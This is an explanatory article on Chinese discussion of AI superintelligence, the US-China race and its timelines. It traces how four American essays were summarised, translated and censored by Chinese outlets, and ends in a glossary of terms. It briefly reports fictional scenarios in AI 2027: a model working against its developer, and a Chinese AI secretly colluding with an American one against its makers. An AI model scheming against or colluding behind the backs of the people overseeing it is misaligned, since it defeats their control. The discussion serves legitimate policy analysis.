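# How China discusses AI superintelligence, the AI race with the United States, and forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive

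## The American claims and the Chinese speakers who respond to them

Chinese debate about superintelligent AI takes much of its vocabulary from the United States and draws heavily on four long American essays published between June 2024 and January 2026. The essays argue, in different ways, that AI far more capable than any person could arrive within a few years, and all four give the rivalry between the United States and China a large role. Chinese scientists, officials, companies and internet users have been responding since, sometimes to the essays themselves and sometimes to secondhand accounts of them.

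Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, defines it as AI that could complete and automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or ASI will arrive. There is no agreed test for either, so two people who name the same year may be expecting different things.

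Forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon usually assume recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a human. Even if all that labour speeds up progress only tenfold, a decade of development fits into a year. If the loop does not level off, the result is an intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in capability. The accompanying fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system.

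Race framing describes AI development as a contest between states that one side wins and the other loses. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American version to 2017, and finds that after ChatGPT it relied on the belief that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give the first to reach it lasting dominance. The argument needs all three to be true, because being a few months behind matters little if AGI is decades off, arrives gradually or leaves rivals able to catch up. The framing has also had commercial uses from the start. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

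### The four essays

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the earliest of these claims in June 2024. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expects superintelligence by the end of the decade. He reaches these dates by extending trends. He estimates that the computing power used in training roughly triples each year, that better algorithms provide a similar yearly gain, and that turning chatbots into agents brings further gains. In his view, the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took AI from a preschooler's abilities to those of a smart high-school student, and another jump of that size is due by 2027. After that, he argues, hundreds of millions of AGIs could automate AI research.

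Aschenbrenner's chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological advantage of the coalition in the Gulf War, which destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. He thinks China could compete by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing algorithms from badly guarded American laboratories. He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that are "AGI-pilled" (slang for being convinced that AGI is near and will decide the future) would see that a few months' delay might leave them behind for good. In his view, only a comfortable American lead would allow anyone to slow down and get safety right. Aschenbrenner was forecasting a Chinese bid for superintelligence, not reporting one he had observed. He writes of what will happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party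 (CCP) wakes up to AGI, and says he does not know its intentions.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, was written by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Its argument rests more on how states behave when they are frightened than on when superintelligence will arrive. They reject a US congressional commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Satellites could easily spot the site, they argue, and China "would not sit idle", since it would have to fear both American success and an American accident. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence can expect rivals to sabotage its project, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They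 consider losing control "highly likely and the default" if people start fully automated AI research at full speed with existing safeguards.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends a good deal on what Beijing believes about AI. A government has much more reason to attack a rival's data centre if it expects superintelligence to arrive soon and be decisive than if it sees AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity.

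The third essay, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), is a dated fictional scenario about an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, which stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others. In mid-2026, under the heading "China Wakes Up", the Chinese leader starts to nationalise AI research and gathers computing power at the country's largest nuclear plant, while his spies prepare to steal OpenBrain's model. In the version where the race continues, an AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, and superintelligence follows in December. In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model is working against the company and asks for it to be taken offline, but DeepCent is two months behind and a pause might hand China the lead. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which the race goes on and one in which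 there is a slowdown.

The date in the title of *AI 2027* is better known than the caveats attached to it. The scenario now carries a note that 2027 was the forecasters' most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, records in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that Daniel Kokotajlo's own median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 by January 2026. Later that year, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) compared the scenario with events and found that they were moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of its speed, which is close for a forecast of this kind. The predictions about China were less accurate. The forecasters, who say they are not China experts, saw no sign that the CCP had merged the country's AI projects or put a heavy priority on acquiring computing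 power. Transformer likewise found no concerted government move to centralise it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the most recent essay on 26 January 2026, a date that Fortune (2026) gives in its account of the piece. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He thinks it could be one or two years away and allows that it could be considerably further off. He lists five kinds of danger:

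- AI that pursues aims of its own
- individuals who use AI for mass destruction
- states or companies that use it to seize power
- economic disruption
- the indirect effects of very rapid change

He rejects the view that disaster is inevitable, or that first principles show it to be probable. He ranks the CCP first among the actors who might misuse AI to take power, ahead of democracies, other states with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own. He proposes selling China no advanced chips, chip-making tools or data centres. He adds that he greatly admires the Chinese people and that they are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression.

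### Dates on the Chinese side

- 2017. The State Council, China's cabinet, publishes its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with the aim of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race date from the same year.
- October and November 2022. Washington restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and a month later OpenAI releases ChatGPT. Chinese leaders, who had thought their industry level or ahead in important areas, find it behind.
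- January 2025. DeepSeek, a start-up that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, releases R1, a model that performs close to the best American ones. Official confidence returns.
- August 2025. The State Council issues the AI+ plan for spreading AI through industry, science and public services. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes six priority areas and a target of 90 per cent adoption across wide parts of the economy within five years. The plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence.
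- March 2026. The 15th Five-Year Plan speaks of exploring development paths for general artificial intelligence.
- September 2026. American calls to slow AI development set off a dispute that reaches China.
- November 2026. A Communist Party journal carries an article that warns about human survival.

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that Chinese AI policy followed a cycle in the years up to 2025. When the Party thinks China is technologically weak, it loosens regulation so that companies can grow, and when it feels strong, it tightens regulation again. DeepSeek upset this pattern because technological confidence rose while the economy stayed weak, and Singer and Sheehan did not claim to know which would influence policy more. The cycle concerns regulation, but it also bears on speech, since the same remark about AI may be riskier when the Party feels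 confident than when it feels anxious.

### Who speaks in China

Party and state bodies speak through plans, regulations and set-piece speeches, and they set the limits for everyone else. The Cyberspace Administration of China polices online content and writes most of the rules for algorithms, the National Development and Reform Commission promotes economic growth, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs deals with other governments. Because their jobs differ, it can matter a lot which of them is speaking. Singer and Sheehan write that when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent some of its best technical people to talk about safety, the Chinese side had more diplomats with other priorities, and the talks stalled. Top-level statements also differ in emphasis. Xi Jinping has told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leading body,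 that AI could bring unprecedented risks, while the Development and Reform Commission has likened it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

The commission made that comparison in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, where policy articles usually carry some official weight. State ownership alone does not give an article that weight. The Paper (澎湃新闻), for example, is a state media outlet that also reports foreign AI essays as news, and its summaries of them are not Party positions.

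Policy advisers at universities and think tanks have more room to disagree, chiefly before a decision is final. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied more quietly. The version published in July adopted many of the suggestions. Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar, adapted a familiar Party phrase for the title of an analysis of the episode, to the effect that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Permitted disagreement is roughly of this kind, concerning means rather than ends and borrowing the Party's own language.

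Laboratory heads include the leaders of state-backed institutes, such as Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the founders of private companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said publicly that they want to build AGI, so the goal is not taboo. Leading labs and researchers do face other constraints. Provincial authorities reportedly screen investors before they can meet DeepSeek's management, some DeepSeek staff have reportedly handed in their passports, and the government has directed leading AI researchers to avoid travel to the United States. The people who know most about the best Chinese models may therefore be among the least free to discuss them, so a long silence from DeepSeek is weak evidence of what its engineers think.

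Technology media bring most of the foreign argument to a wider public. AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心) publish through public accounts on the messaging app WeChat, and each has millions of followers. Financial sites such as Sina Finance and Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) cover the same topics for investors. Editors at these outlets censor themselves, leaving material out to avoid punishment even without an order to do so, and passages about the CCP are obvious candidates for omission.

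Ordinary users write on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site that favours long replies, on WeChat, on the short-post network Weibo and under videos on Bilibili. They can be gloomy, funny or rude about AI, but the authorities worry more about how widely a post spreads. Singer and Sheehan point out that a viral post threatens the Party's control of information in a way that a chatbot's error in a private conversation does not. Research on these users covers some platforms better than others. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) analyses more than 60 mainland sources on the four essays and draws heavily on WeChat accounts, news and finance sites and Zhihu. It does not discuss Weibo or Bilibili, so it probably over-represents people who like to read long articles about technology.

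### Weighing a public statement

A Chinese professor who warns about superintelligence in public might be sincere, following an instruction, or trying to look far-sighted. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay by Karson Elmgren, considers all three possibilities and concludes that such statements are still informative. Experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and some repeat messages they have been told to promote. But they have considerable leeway where the leadership has not yet settled on a view, and what they say on those subjects gives some indication of what they think. A scientist who raises a danger that the latest plan leaves out therefore reveals more than one who repeats the plan's wording.

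Most of the remarks Elmgren collected were in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, many of them from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody had promoted them abroad. They are therefore unlikely to have been meant to deceive Washington, although some Americans suspect that Chinese talk of AI safety is a show for foreigners. That suspicion is more plausible for statements made in English at international summits.

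A speaker's record also helps show whether he is sincere. In 2015, long before the subject was fashionable, Huang Tiejun was already writing about machines that surpass the human brain, so he is less likely to be posturing. How a speaker uses money and staff is better evidence than his speeches, because it is harder to fake. Zhou Bowen calls for safety work to keep pace with capabilities, and his laboratory does some of the best safety research in China. Huang has called for heavy investment in managing risk, but his academy has produced little safety research. A speaker may also have a commercial interest in what he says. Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, has warned for years about unreliable AI, and Logogram notes that he is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. American speakers need the same check, since Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund shortly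 after his essay came out and Amodei runs one of the companies in the race.

Omissions are the hardest to interpret. When a Chinese summary of an American essay leaves out the rivalry with China, the editor may have been afraid to include it or may have thought readers cared more about the technology. AI Frontiers attributes such omissions to both motives, but the published text alone usually doesn't show which one led to a particular cut.

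## How American essays reach Chinese readers and what is cut

*AI 2027* went online on 3 April 2025, and within a day the WeChat account AI Era (新智元) published a Chinese summary under a headline about a "doomsday timeline" in which humans become NPCs, the background characters of a video game. Sina Finance and The Paper then republished the article, so a text written for technology enthusiasts also reached investors and the readers of a state news outlet. The same day, a Zhihu user asked what people thought of the forecast, an account affiliated with Peking University summarized it on Weibo, and a blogger named Liu Wei published a long analysis. The first Bilibili video went up the next morning.

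Two small studies have examined how American essays reach Chinese readers. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* was posted in April 2025 by users jeanne_ and eeeee on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk. It covers nine Chinese items, nearly all from the first four days after the report's release. The other is the AI Frontiers study of May 2026 by Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical who had trained in written Chinese for a posting to Hong Kong. He did the research as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

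### The first summary

AI Era's article opens with a timeline of eight dates. The world's most expensive AI arrives in late 2025, programming becomes automated in early 2026, and AI replaces some jobs late that year. AGI comes in July 2027, and by December an AI called Agent-5 is consolidating its power while people have a few months left to control their future. The timeline omits the original scenario's mid-2026 entry, "China Wakes Up", and jeanne_ and eeeee found that everything else about China was missing too.

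Cutting DeepCent avoids offending Chinese readers, but it also removes the explanation for why nobody stops to prevent AI from escaping human control. In the original, OpenBrain hesitates to shut down a model it distrusts because DeepCent is close behind. Readers of the edited timeline still learn that AI may escape control, but the events look like the natural course of the technology or the carelessness of one American company.

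The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), an English-language Malaysian reprint of a New York Times column, came out on the same day as AI Era's article and opens with Chinese spies who have stolen American AI secrets. AI Era's editors knew about the Chinese part of the story when they left it out. They had probably read the column, since they quote its author, Kevin Roose, among the critics at the end of their article. They also tell readers that some experts find the forecast neither scientific nor realistic, and that some of the forecasters' views are extreme.

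AI Era wrote in its headline that the report has 76 pages, when it has 71, and several other Chinese posts repeat the error. jeanne_ and eeeee take this as a sign that the writers were copying from one another. Anyone who copies a summary also copies its omissions, so an omission shared by several posts may come from one editor's decision.

### Sixty-one articles on four essays

Duff's sample for AI Frontiers contains 61 mainland sources, with more than 20 each on *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, 13 on *Situational Awareness*, and only six on *Superintelligence Strategy*. Part of the interest in *Situational Awareness* came about a year after its publication, when the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund drew new attention to him. Some of those readers presumably wanted to know how he had made his money.

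Most of the 61 items had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Duff estimates total readership at probably over a million each for *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, and in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. On Zhihu, the threads about Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views and those about *AI 2027* nearly 200,000. These figures count views rather than people, so someone who read the same article on WeChat and Sina Finance may well be counted twice. A million views is small for a country with more than a billion internet users, but large compared with the number of people in China who build AI systems, invest in them or write rules for them.

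Commercial technology and finance outlets provided nearly all the Chinese coverage of these essays, and state bodies showed little interest. The only state-linked attention AI Frontiers found was The Paper's coverage of *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank's discussion of *Superintelligence Strategy*.

Duff classed 85 per cent of the sources (about 52 of 61) as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay's claims. He calls the overall pattern serious and sympathetic, which goes further than this figure. Reporting a foreign essay without comment is also the easiest way to fill a page, and it commits the editor to nothing. Some examples are warmer than neutral. AI Era's summary of Amodei's essay, published the day after the original, compared powerful AI to a sword of Damocles and called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he is one of the best-known supporters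 of keeping American chips out of China. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat while the front of their car has already gone over a cliff.

Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, almost always in passing. The share mentioning it was 60 per cent for *AI 2027* and 18 per cent for Amodei's essay. AI Frontiers gives only percentages, but its published figures allow a rough estimate of the counts.

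| Essay | Chinese sources | Share mentioning US-China competition | Number mentioning it (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | about 20 | 60% | about 12 |
| Amodei's essay | about 22 | 18% | about 4 |
| *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* together | 19 (13 and 6) | not given | about 10 |
| All four | 61 | 43% | about 26 |

The last column is an estimate. The two less popular essays account for 19 of the 61 sources, which leaves 42 for the other two. A split of 20 and 22 fits the percentages best, since 12 is 60 per cent of 20 and 4 is 18 per cent of 22. Twenty is not "over 20", though, so one or two of these numbers may be off by one. The calculation also assumes that Duff assigned each source to a single essay. The remaining ten mentions of the rivalry can't be divided confidently between the two less popular essays. Even if all six articles on *Superintelligence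 Strategy* brought it up, which is likely for an essay about deterrence, at least four of the 13 on *Situational Awareness* did too.

Four articles out of 22 is very few for an essay that ranks the CCP first among those who might seize power with AI. The structure of the two texts probably explains part of the gap. China is a character in the plot of *AI 2027*, so a writer who removes it has to rework the story, as AI Era did. Amodei's essay sorts dangers under five headings and discusses China mostly under one of them. A summary can cover that heading in a sentence about the misuse of AI to seize power and move on to unemployment. The account 硅星GenAI did roughly this, writing of "misuse for seizing power" in general terms.

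A message about cooperation reached Chinese readers more easily. In April 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on AI and human extinction, where the Chinese academics Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke. A prominent Chinese commentary on the event ran on several sites. According to AI Frontiers, it stressed Sanders's fears for human survival and his proposal for a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements.

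### Nine items from the first days

The earlier study is useful because it examines each item, including those that hardly anyone saw. Five of the nine (56 per cent) mention the rivalry between the two countries, some at length, and four leave it out. Duff found a similar share, 60 per cent, for the same essay a year later with a bigger sample.

The fullest account of the Chinese storyline was on Juejin, a site for programmers, under the title "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article". The post covers the race, the theft of the model and even Taiwan. It includes both endings, one in which AI kills humanity with a biological weapon and one in which a small American committee brings its AI under control and strikes a deal with a weaker Chinese AI. It also explains that rivalry leads both countries to cut corners on safety, which AI Era's timeline left out. jeanne_ and eeeee think the science fiction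 label let the author publish this. It may have, but the post had only 24 views two weeks later, so it needed little protection.

Liu Wei's blog post is the most thorough of the nine. It describes how, in the forecast, China brings its AI research together, steals model weights (the trained parameters that make a model work) and still lags behind, and how a Chinese AI betrays its makers in secret talks with an American one. Liu also raises objections about energy and training data, and compares the forecast with more cautious ones. He calls China 东大, literally "East Big", throughout. The study treats this as light camouflage, but the expression is also a common joke among Chinese internet users, who may use it with nothing to hide. Liu publishes on WordPress, which is hard to run from inside China, so he may not live there. He follows the story only as far as October 2027 on the path where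 the race continues, and leaves out the more hopeful ending, in which people keep some control.

A Bilibili user called 7okis made a video walking through the scenario, which kept most of the early scenes involving China but skipped the protests against the Chinese government near the end. Another account uploaded a subtitled podcast interview with Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write *AI 2027*. The original lasts three hours, but the upload runs for 46 minutes and stops before the sections on the race with China, nationalising AI companies, and misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. jeanne_ and eeeee could not find the missing parts elsewhere on the account.

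The cropped podcast is one of their weaker examples of suspected censorship. The upload consists of the first four sections in their original order, so the uploader may simply have got tired of subtitling after 46 minutes. The missing part also includes a section on whether superintelligence could transform science, which a censor would have no reason to cut.

On Tencent News, Liu Pangpang called the report scare-mongering but worth a read. He left out DeepCent and the rivalry but kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026, and added with a smile that surely "we" had woken up ahead of schedule. The study interprets "we" as ordinary Chinese people rather than the state. It could just as easily refer to DeepSeek, which had released its R1 model less than three months earlier.

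The Zhihu thread differs from all of these because its readers plainly knew the original, including what it said about China, and many resented it. The thread drew at least 36 answers. One user asked why former OpenAI people hated China when, by his figure, 28 per cent of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants. Some demanded a harder line towards the United States or called for Beijing to take Taiwan. Others dismissed the forecast as "semi-science fiction" written to influence American policy. In a more technical criticism, Hu Yiming placed the report in an "AGI Manhattan" consensus around OpenAI, questioned its assumptions about how hard AI is to control, and objected to its support for closed models and chip controls. Another user, Arima Kana, took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had done well.

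This thread matters for interpreting Duff's 85 per cent. Among Chinese readers who saw *AI 2027* with its villain included, a recurring reaction was anger at the villain's nationality. AI Era's version left out what angered them. Such cuts may therefore partly explain the friendly reception of American essays in China, but nobody has compared how readers respond to cut and uncut versions of the same text.

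### Why one study found few readers and the other a million

jeanne_ and eeeee describe engagement as low across the board, while AI Frontiers estimates a readership of more than a million for the same essay. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. The low numbers in the earlier study belong to personal blogs and small video channels: 24 views for the science fiction post, 105 for 7okis and 844 for the podcast. The Zhihu thread in the same study had 155,480 views. For the AI Era article, which almost certainly had the widest circulation of the nine because it ran in three places, the study has no readership figure from Sina Finance or The Paper.

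Duff had a year more to work with, so he could also count everything written after the first week. His sample leans towards the big WeChat accounts and the sites that republish them, and most of his items had over 1,000 views. Among the first nine, only the Zhihu thread is known to have had that many. On Zhihu, however, most of the attention seems to have come at the start. A single thread already had 155,000 views in April 2025, and all the threads on *AI 2027* together had nearly 200,000 by the following spring.

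Duff does not discuss video, and the earlier study includes two Bilibili uploads that hardly anyone watched, so neither can show whether a popular video ever brought these ideas to people who don't read technology news. Neither sample could include private WeChat groups, where colleagues share articles.

### A translation with holes in it

A summary has to leave things out, so its omissions are weaker evidence of deliberate cutting than omissions from a translation that claims to be complete. Wall Street News (Wallstreetcn) published such a translation of Amodei's essay on 29 January 2026, three days after the original, below its own long summary. AI Frontiers reports that the translation left out only the paragraph that singles out the CCP.

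More than that paragraph is missing. Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026), which the investment site Longport carries in English, departs from Amodei's chapter on seizing power in several places:

- Amodei's list of actors to worry about starts with the CCP. The translated list starts with democracies.
- Amodei describes four tools that AI could give to autocrats. The translation has three. The missing one is surveillance, where he imagines a government reading all electronic communication and listing everyone who disagrees with it.
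- Amodei writes that nobody should sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the CCP. The translation goes straight to the next sentence, about chips being the main bottleneck, and then attacks the arguments for "this sale" without having mentioned a sale.
- A remark about TikTok as a channel for CCP propaganda is gone, and so are two comparisons between China and less dangerous autocracies.

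The hasty editing left inconsistencies. The last of the three remaining tools refers back to three earlier ones, but only two are there. Later, Amodei returns to his list and names domestic mass surveillance as a line that no democracy should cross, although the translation has cut that item from the list. His example is an American government that records conversations on street corners. As a result, the United States is the only country that the translated chapter names in connection with mass surveillance.

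The chapter still says that drones could help defend Taiwan and that Taiwan is a democracy under attack. It still places China several years behind the United States in making advanced chips and opposes boosting China's AI industry. It also keeps Amodei's suggestion that dictatorship may become unacceptable in an age of powerful AI, and his wish that democracies use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. Some of his harshest words for autocracy are milder, but this may not be deliberate, because Longport's text was translated into Chinese and back into English. Double translation can change single words, but it is unlikely to remove whole paragraphs.

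The cuts removed every place where Amodei names the CCP in this chapter, but left several passages that most Chinese readers would recognise as being about their own government. The surveillance item is a partial exception. It mentions the CCP only in its last few words, which an editor could have trimmed, but the whole item was cut. Finding and silencing dissenters was apparently too sensitive a subject even without naming the CCP.

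### Who makes the cuts

State instruction is the least supported explanation for the cuts, though it is the first that occurs to many foreign readers. All four essays are freely accessible in mainland China, according to AI Frontiers, and jeanne_ and eeeee found that the *AI 2027* website opened there without a VPN, even though the text includes a scenario for a coup against the CCP. A censor who wanted to keep the story from Chinese readers would presumably have blocked the website first.

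The earlier study treats only the AI Era article as suspicious, because it ran on two mainstream platforms, one of them state-owned, and raises the question of whether the publishers or someone above them had ordered the changes. But the article appeared first on WeChat, then on Sina Finance and last on The Paper, the state-owned outlet. The references to China were already gone when The Paper republished it. AI Era's editors may have had such republication in mind when they wrote the article, which would be a kind of pressure from above, though not an instruction.

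An instruction would also tend to produce uniform cuts, but these vary widely. Wallstreetcn kept mentions of Taiwan and removed mentions of the CCP. A Chinese headhunting firm that translated the same essay replaced Amodei's "CCP" with "large state entities", which kept his point but hid its target. Liu Pangpang dropped the rivalry and joked about China waking up.

A comparison with American coverage gives some support to Duff's other explanation, that editors follow their readers' preference for technology over geopolitics. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a digest published the same day as Amodei's essay, quotes his description of China as an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state and the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. It leaves out his proposal to deny China chips, which he considers perhaps the most important single step. Wallstreetcn's own summary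 leaves out the CCP but stresses that Amodei wants strict controls on chip exports. Its readers are investors, and chip controls move share prices. Fear of censorship doesn't explain what Axios left out, so it probably doesn't explain every Chinese omission either.

However, taste doesn't explain why the headhunting firm used a politer name for the Communist Party, since a writer who found geopolitics dull would leave the passage out. It also doesn't explain why a translator worked through some 19,000 words but skipped the paragraphs that name the Party. Self-censorship is by far the most likely explanation in these cases, and both studies lean towards it. The short summaries, which make up a large part of the evidence, would read the same whether the editors acted out of taste or caution, and neither study interviewed them.

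Neither study tests whether machine translation caused some of the cuts. The only full Chinese translation of *AI 2027* that jeanne_ and eeeee came across was credited to Gemini 2.5, Google's model, and an outlet that has to publish a very long essay within three days has good reason to use a machine. A Chinese language model trained to avoid criticism of the Party might soften or skip critical passages without any editor deciding that it should. Comparing the published version with translations by a few Chinese models would be an easy way to check.

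### Whether the cuts reveal what Beijing thinks

Censorship could indicate whether the Chinese leadership has begun to take AGI seriously, as it does in *AI 2027*, according to jeanne_ and eeeee. They reason that a government that saw AGI as a matter of national security would stop letting people discuss it freely. The authorities would block foreign AGI forecasts more consistently, especially those that show China in a contest with other powers. Domestic discussion would become more tightly controlled and more uniform, and official messages about China's AI capabilities and ambitions would appear. If none of this happened, AGI might not yet be a security priority.

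Duff's study can be used to check the proposal thirteen months later, although he did not design it for that purpose. In May 2026 the essays were still accessible, coverage still varied between outlets, and AI Frontiers saw no coherent state-led narrative about transformative AI. By the proposal's criteria, Beijing had not woken up by then. The Party journal's November 2026 article might count towards the third change, but it warned about human survival, whereas the proposal was about statements of Chinese strength.

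The US-China rivalry was mentioned in 60 per cent of articles about *AI 2027*, which came out in April 2025, and in 18 per cent of those about Amodei's essay, which came out in January 2026. This drop is weak evidence of growing caution, because the two essays treat China so differently that it would be likely even if nothing had changed in Beijing. A fair test would compare coverage of similar texts at different dates, such as a new edition of *AI 2027* and the old one.

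The proposal's own account of censorship raises a deeper problem. According to that account, Chinese censors give priority to material that could mobilise large numbers of people and do not try to remove everything sensitive. If so, they would leave a long English essay about superintelligence alone because it won't bring anyone onto the streets, even if the Politburo discussed AGI every week. The essay's survival is therefore considerable evidence about the size of its audience but very little evidence about strategy.

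The content of the cuts also suggests that editors are at present applying the ordinary limits on writing about the Party, and that AGI itself has not become a sensitive subject. The missing passages name the CCP, describe the surveillance of dissidents or cast China as the enemy, and Chinese editors would treat such passages with the same care in an essay on any other subject. Wallstreetcn printed the material on forecasts, computing power and AI that improves itself, and its headline said that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners would arrive within one or two years. AI Era gave its readers a predicted month for the arrival of AGI.

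A state that took AGI seriously might also restrict people and laboratories before it censored articles. The Chinese government, for instance, has told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, but Chinese readers could still open *AI 2027* in May 2026. Restricting people and laboratories requires a government to give up more than deleting articles does, so it is better evidence of the government's priorities. Censorship might still become informative if its target changed. If Chinese outlets began to cut technical forecasts, or if posts about the progress of domestic laboratories began to disappear, the old taboo on criticising the Party would no longer explain what was being removed.

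### Volunteer translators

Duff's main conclusion for AI Frontiers is that Western writing on AI risk reaches Chinese readers without any outreach, although Western writers sometimes assume it needs deliberate translation before it can matter in China. He adds that it may also reach policy, citing Matt Sheehan's research, according to which Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers take in foreign debates about AI and feed them into the making of regulations. The route he describes is plausible, but he doesn't trace any idea from the four essays to a Chinese official or engineer. He also thinks that diplomats can now skip the basics when they talk to well-informed Chinese counterparts, but a counterpart who knows Amodei only from Wallstreetcn's translation will not have read what Amodei says about the CCP.

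Volunteers also translate for Chinese readers, on a much smaller scale. One such group, known from Zhihu, is Thoughts Memo 汉化组 (2022); 汉化组 is the usual term for amateurs who translate foreign works into Chinese. It has kept a public collection of its translations on GitHub since September 2022. The collection is labelled education, learning and translation, so AI is at most a minor topic there. Even less public information is available about Babel Translation, another volunteer effort.

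A single blogger can bring American AI research to Chinese readers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Zhang, 2026) summarises an Anthropic study on training AI models to behave well and links to a full Chinese translation with notes. Chunhao Zhang's blog also covers other technical work from Anthropic. These posts contain little that would worry a censor, so they don't show whether a volunteer would be more willing than an editor to keep passages about the Party.

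*Translating Everything with LLMs*, a LessWrong post, proposes using language models to translate the whole literature on AI safety into every major language. The cost might be very low, and a text meant for a wide public, such as *AI 2027*, could come out in many languages from the start. Publishing a Chinese version alongside the English one would at least give readers a complete text to check a newspaper's version against.

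It is less certain that many people would read a better translation. The Gemini translation of *AI 2027* was complete and free, but it had 105 views when the Zhihu thread about the same report had more than 155,000. Most Chinese readers who were curious about the forecast preferred a short account and an argument about it, as most American readers probably did. A better translation would help them only if AI Era or Wallstreetcn used it.

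## How key terms change in translation

Even a complete translation can mislead, because some Chinese terms have broader or narrower meanings than the American terms they translate. American and Chinese specialists who have met since 2019 for unofficial talks on AI and national security noticed this problem early. According to Brookings (2025), the American think tank that holds the talks with Tsinghua University, the lack of shared definitions kept participants from understanding each other's views precisely. To help fix this, each side wrote its own set of definitions for Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides then proposed 20 terms for the risks of AI in February 2025, and each side defined nine of them.

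These are the words that matter most in arguments about superintelligence and the race to build it:

| Chinese | Pinyin | Literal rendering | Usual English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 通用人工智能 | tongyong rengong zhineng | general-use artificial intelligence | AGI, or general-purpose AI |
| 超级智能, 超级人工智能 | chaoji zhineng, chaoji rengong zhineng | super-grade (artificial) intelligence | superintelligence |
| 安全 | anquan | safe and whole | safety, security |
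| 失控 | shikong | lose control | loss of control |
| 可控 | kekong | can be controlled | controllable |
| 对齐 | duiqi | line up evenly | alignment |
| 智能爆发 | zhineng baofa | intelligence bursts out | intelligence explosion, or burst |
| 智能爆炸 | zhineng baozha | intelligence explodes | intelligence explosion |
| 竞争 | jingzheng | compete, contend | competition |
| 竞赛 | jingsai | contest, match | race |
| 军备竞赛 | junbei jingsai | armaments contest | arms race |
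| 博弈 | boyi | play a board game | strategic contest |

### 通用人工智能: AGI or general-purpose AI

"Artificial general intelligence" is translated as 通用人工智能. The word for "general", 通用, describes things that work everywhere or for everyone, such as a standard spare part. A Chinese reader who doesn't follow AI will probably take the phrase to mean AI that can do many jobs, which is a lower standard than the English term implies.

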